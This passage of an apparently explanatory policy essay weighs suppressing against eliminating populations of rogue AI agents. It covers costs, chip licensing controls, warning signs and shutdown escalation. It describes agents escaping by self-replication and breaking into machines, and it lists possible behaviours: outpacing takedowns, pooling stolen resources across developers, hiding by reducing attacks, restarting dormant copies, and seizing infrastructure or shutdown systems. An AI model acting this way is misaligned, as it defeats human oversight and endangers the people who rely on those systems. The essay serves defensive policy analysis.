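The chances may not be independent, which affects whether suppression would work. Suppose all 1,000 agents are copies of a model with the same hidden flaw, so in any year either all of them cause the disaster or none do. With a yearly chance of one in 10,000, the risk over ten years is only 0.1 percent, much less than 63 percent. But cutting the population to 100 would not reduce that risk, because even one copy would be as dangerous as 1,000.

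Cooperation could have the opposite effect. If it took 500 agents working together to cause a disaster, keeping the population at 100 would prevent it, whereas letting it grow to 1,000 could be very dangerous. Suppression would then work better than the calculation for independent agents suggests. But defenders would have to know roughly how many agents it would take to cause a disaster and be able to count them, and neither seems likely at present.

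### Eliminate once or control forever?

Elimination may still be worthwhile if it costs far more than a year of control. In the earlier model of spam, the cheapest policy left some spam in place and cost 20 a year, half for control and half for the remaining harm. Suppose that a rogue AI population costs the same. At a discount rate of 5 percent, paying 20 a year forever is equivalent to paying this much now:

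20 ÷ 0.05 = 400

A government should be willing to pay up to 400 to eliminate the agents if they would never return and control could stop, because 400 invested at 5 percent would earn 20 every year.

However, control would probably have to continue after the agents were removed, because anyone with a suitable open-weight model could release new ones. Removal would therefore be what public health calls elimination, which needs continuing measures, rather than eradication. If control still cost 10 a year, removing the agents would save only the 10 a year of harm, and would be worth 200.

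| Assumption | Most that elimination is worth |
|---|---|
| The agents never return and control stops | 400 |
| The agents never return but control continues at 10 a year | 200 |
| Control stops, but each year there is a 10% chance that a new population appears | 133 |
| As in the first row, but the agents also had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs 100,000 | 2,400 |

The third figure is 20 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), because the chance of a new population reduces the value of future savings just as a higher discount rate would. In the last row, the 0.1 percent yearly chance of disaster adds an average of 100 a year to the original 20. A thousand independent agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, would together pose about that much risk, so even the most optimistic probability in the previous table could make elimination worth six times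 as much.

Lowering the discount rate to 2 percent also raises the first figure from 400 to 1,000, because future costs count for more. An elimination attempt with a 50 percent chance of success would be worth half as much, or less if the surviving agents learned from its failure how to avoid the next attempt.

By these sums, elimination is the better policy when the population is small and easy to remove, or when it could cause a disaster. Suppression is better when the agents are weak and new ones would soon replace them. Vermeer's most extreme measures would not be justified against a moderate threat, because a worldwide internet shutdown or a series of nuclear explosions could itself be disastrous.

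### Keeping elimination possible

A government can tolerate weak agents more safely if it can still remove them later. Barnett recommends tracking where AI chips are, keeping chip production concentrated among a few suppliers, and encouraging small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying their own chips. Barnett's main aim is to let governments restrain AI development if they decide to, but the same measures would make it harder for rogue agents to find computers to run on.

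A more ambitious idea is to build the control into the chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would cut off an agent's computing. The chips would have to resist sophisticated tampering, and every country with access to advanced chips would need to adopt them. The scheme would not affect unlicensed chips already in use, and whoever controlled the licences would gain enormous power over lawful users.

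These measures require resources even if the agents never become dangerous, but without them a government that chose tolerance might be unable to reverse that decision.

### When to change policy

The clearest reason to move towards elimination would be agents gaining new abilities. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI models could not reliably complete key steps in replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In Palisade Research's experiments, agents have since copied themselves by breaking into machines instead. If escaped agents could pass identity checks, or find and take over suitable machines without being told where to look, defenders could no longer rely on those steps to slow them down.

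Governments should also act if a population contains a model that could help make biological weapons or do advanced AI research. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could help develop a more dangerous successor, or if somebody could modify it to do so, even if it can't cause a catastrophe itself. For such a system, whether any copies remain matters more than how many there are.

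Other warning signs concern the agents' behaviour:

- Copies appear faster than defenders can remove them, even after several takedowns.
- Agents from different developers begin to share money, computing power or stolen passwords.
- Agents keep running after losing their income, or dormant copies restart when controls are relaxed.
- Agents gain access to power, water, hospitals or the systems used to shut them down.
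- Independent estimates of the number of agents begin to disagree widely, which suggests that defenders are losing track of them.

Barnett warns that there may be no reliable sign before the point of no return. Governments should therefore base their decisions mainly on what a model can do in tests, rather than wait for a certain amount of damage. But an early warning will often be a false alarm, so the first response should be easy to reverse. Under OpenAI's new procedure, for example, when the monitoring system raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

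Gruetzemacher proposes that governments escalate similarly, first monitoring more closely and isolating particular machines, then shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and finally shutting off power. The last step could endanger billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so it would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest level. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare quick, flexible containment measures, which would let governments act early without starting with the most destructive options.

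Moving back to suppression should require more evidence than taking the first steps towards elimination. A fall in reported attacks would not be enough, because agents might have cut back their attacks to avoid detection. Better evidence would be several searches by different teams that found only weak agents, followed by a gradual easing of controls in one region without any sign that the agents were recovering. The case for moving back would be stronger still if tests showed that ordinary security could now reliably stop the models the agents were using.

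A government should also return to suppression if elimination is plainly failing. If each campaign removed a few weak agents, shut down many innocent customers' machines and had no lasting effect on the population, the money would be better spent protecting likely targets and watching for more capable agents.
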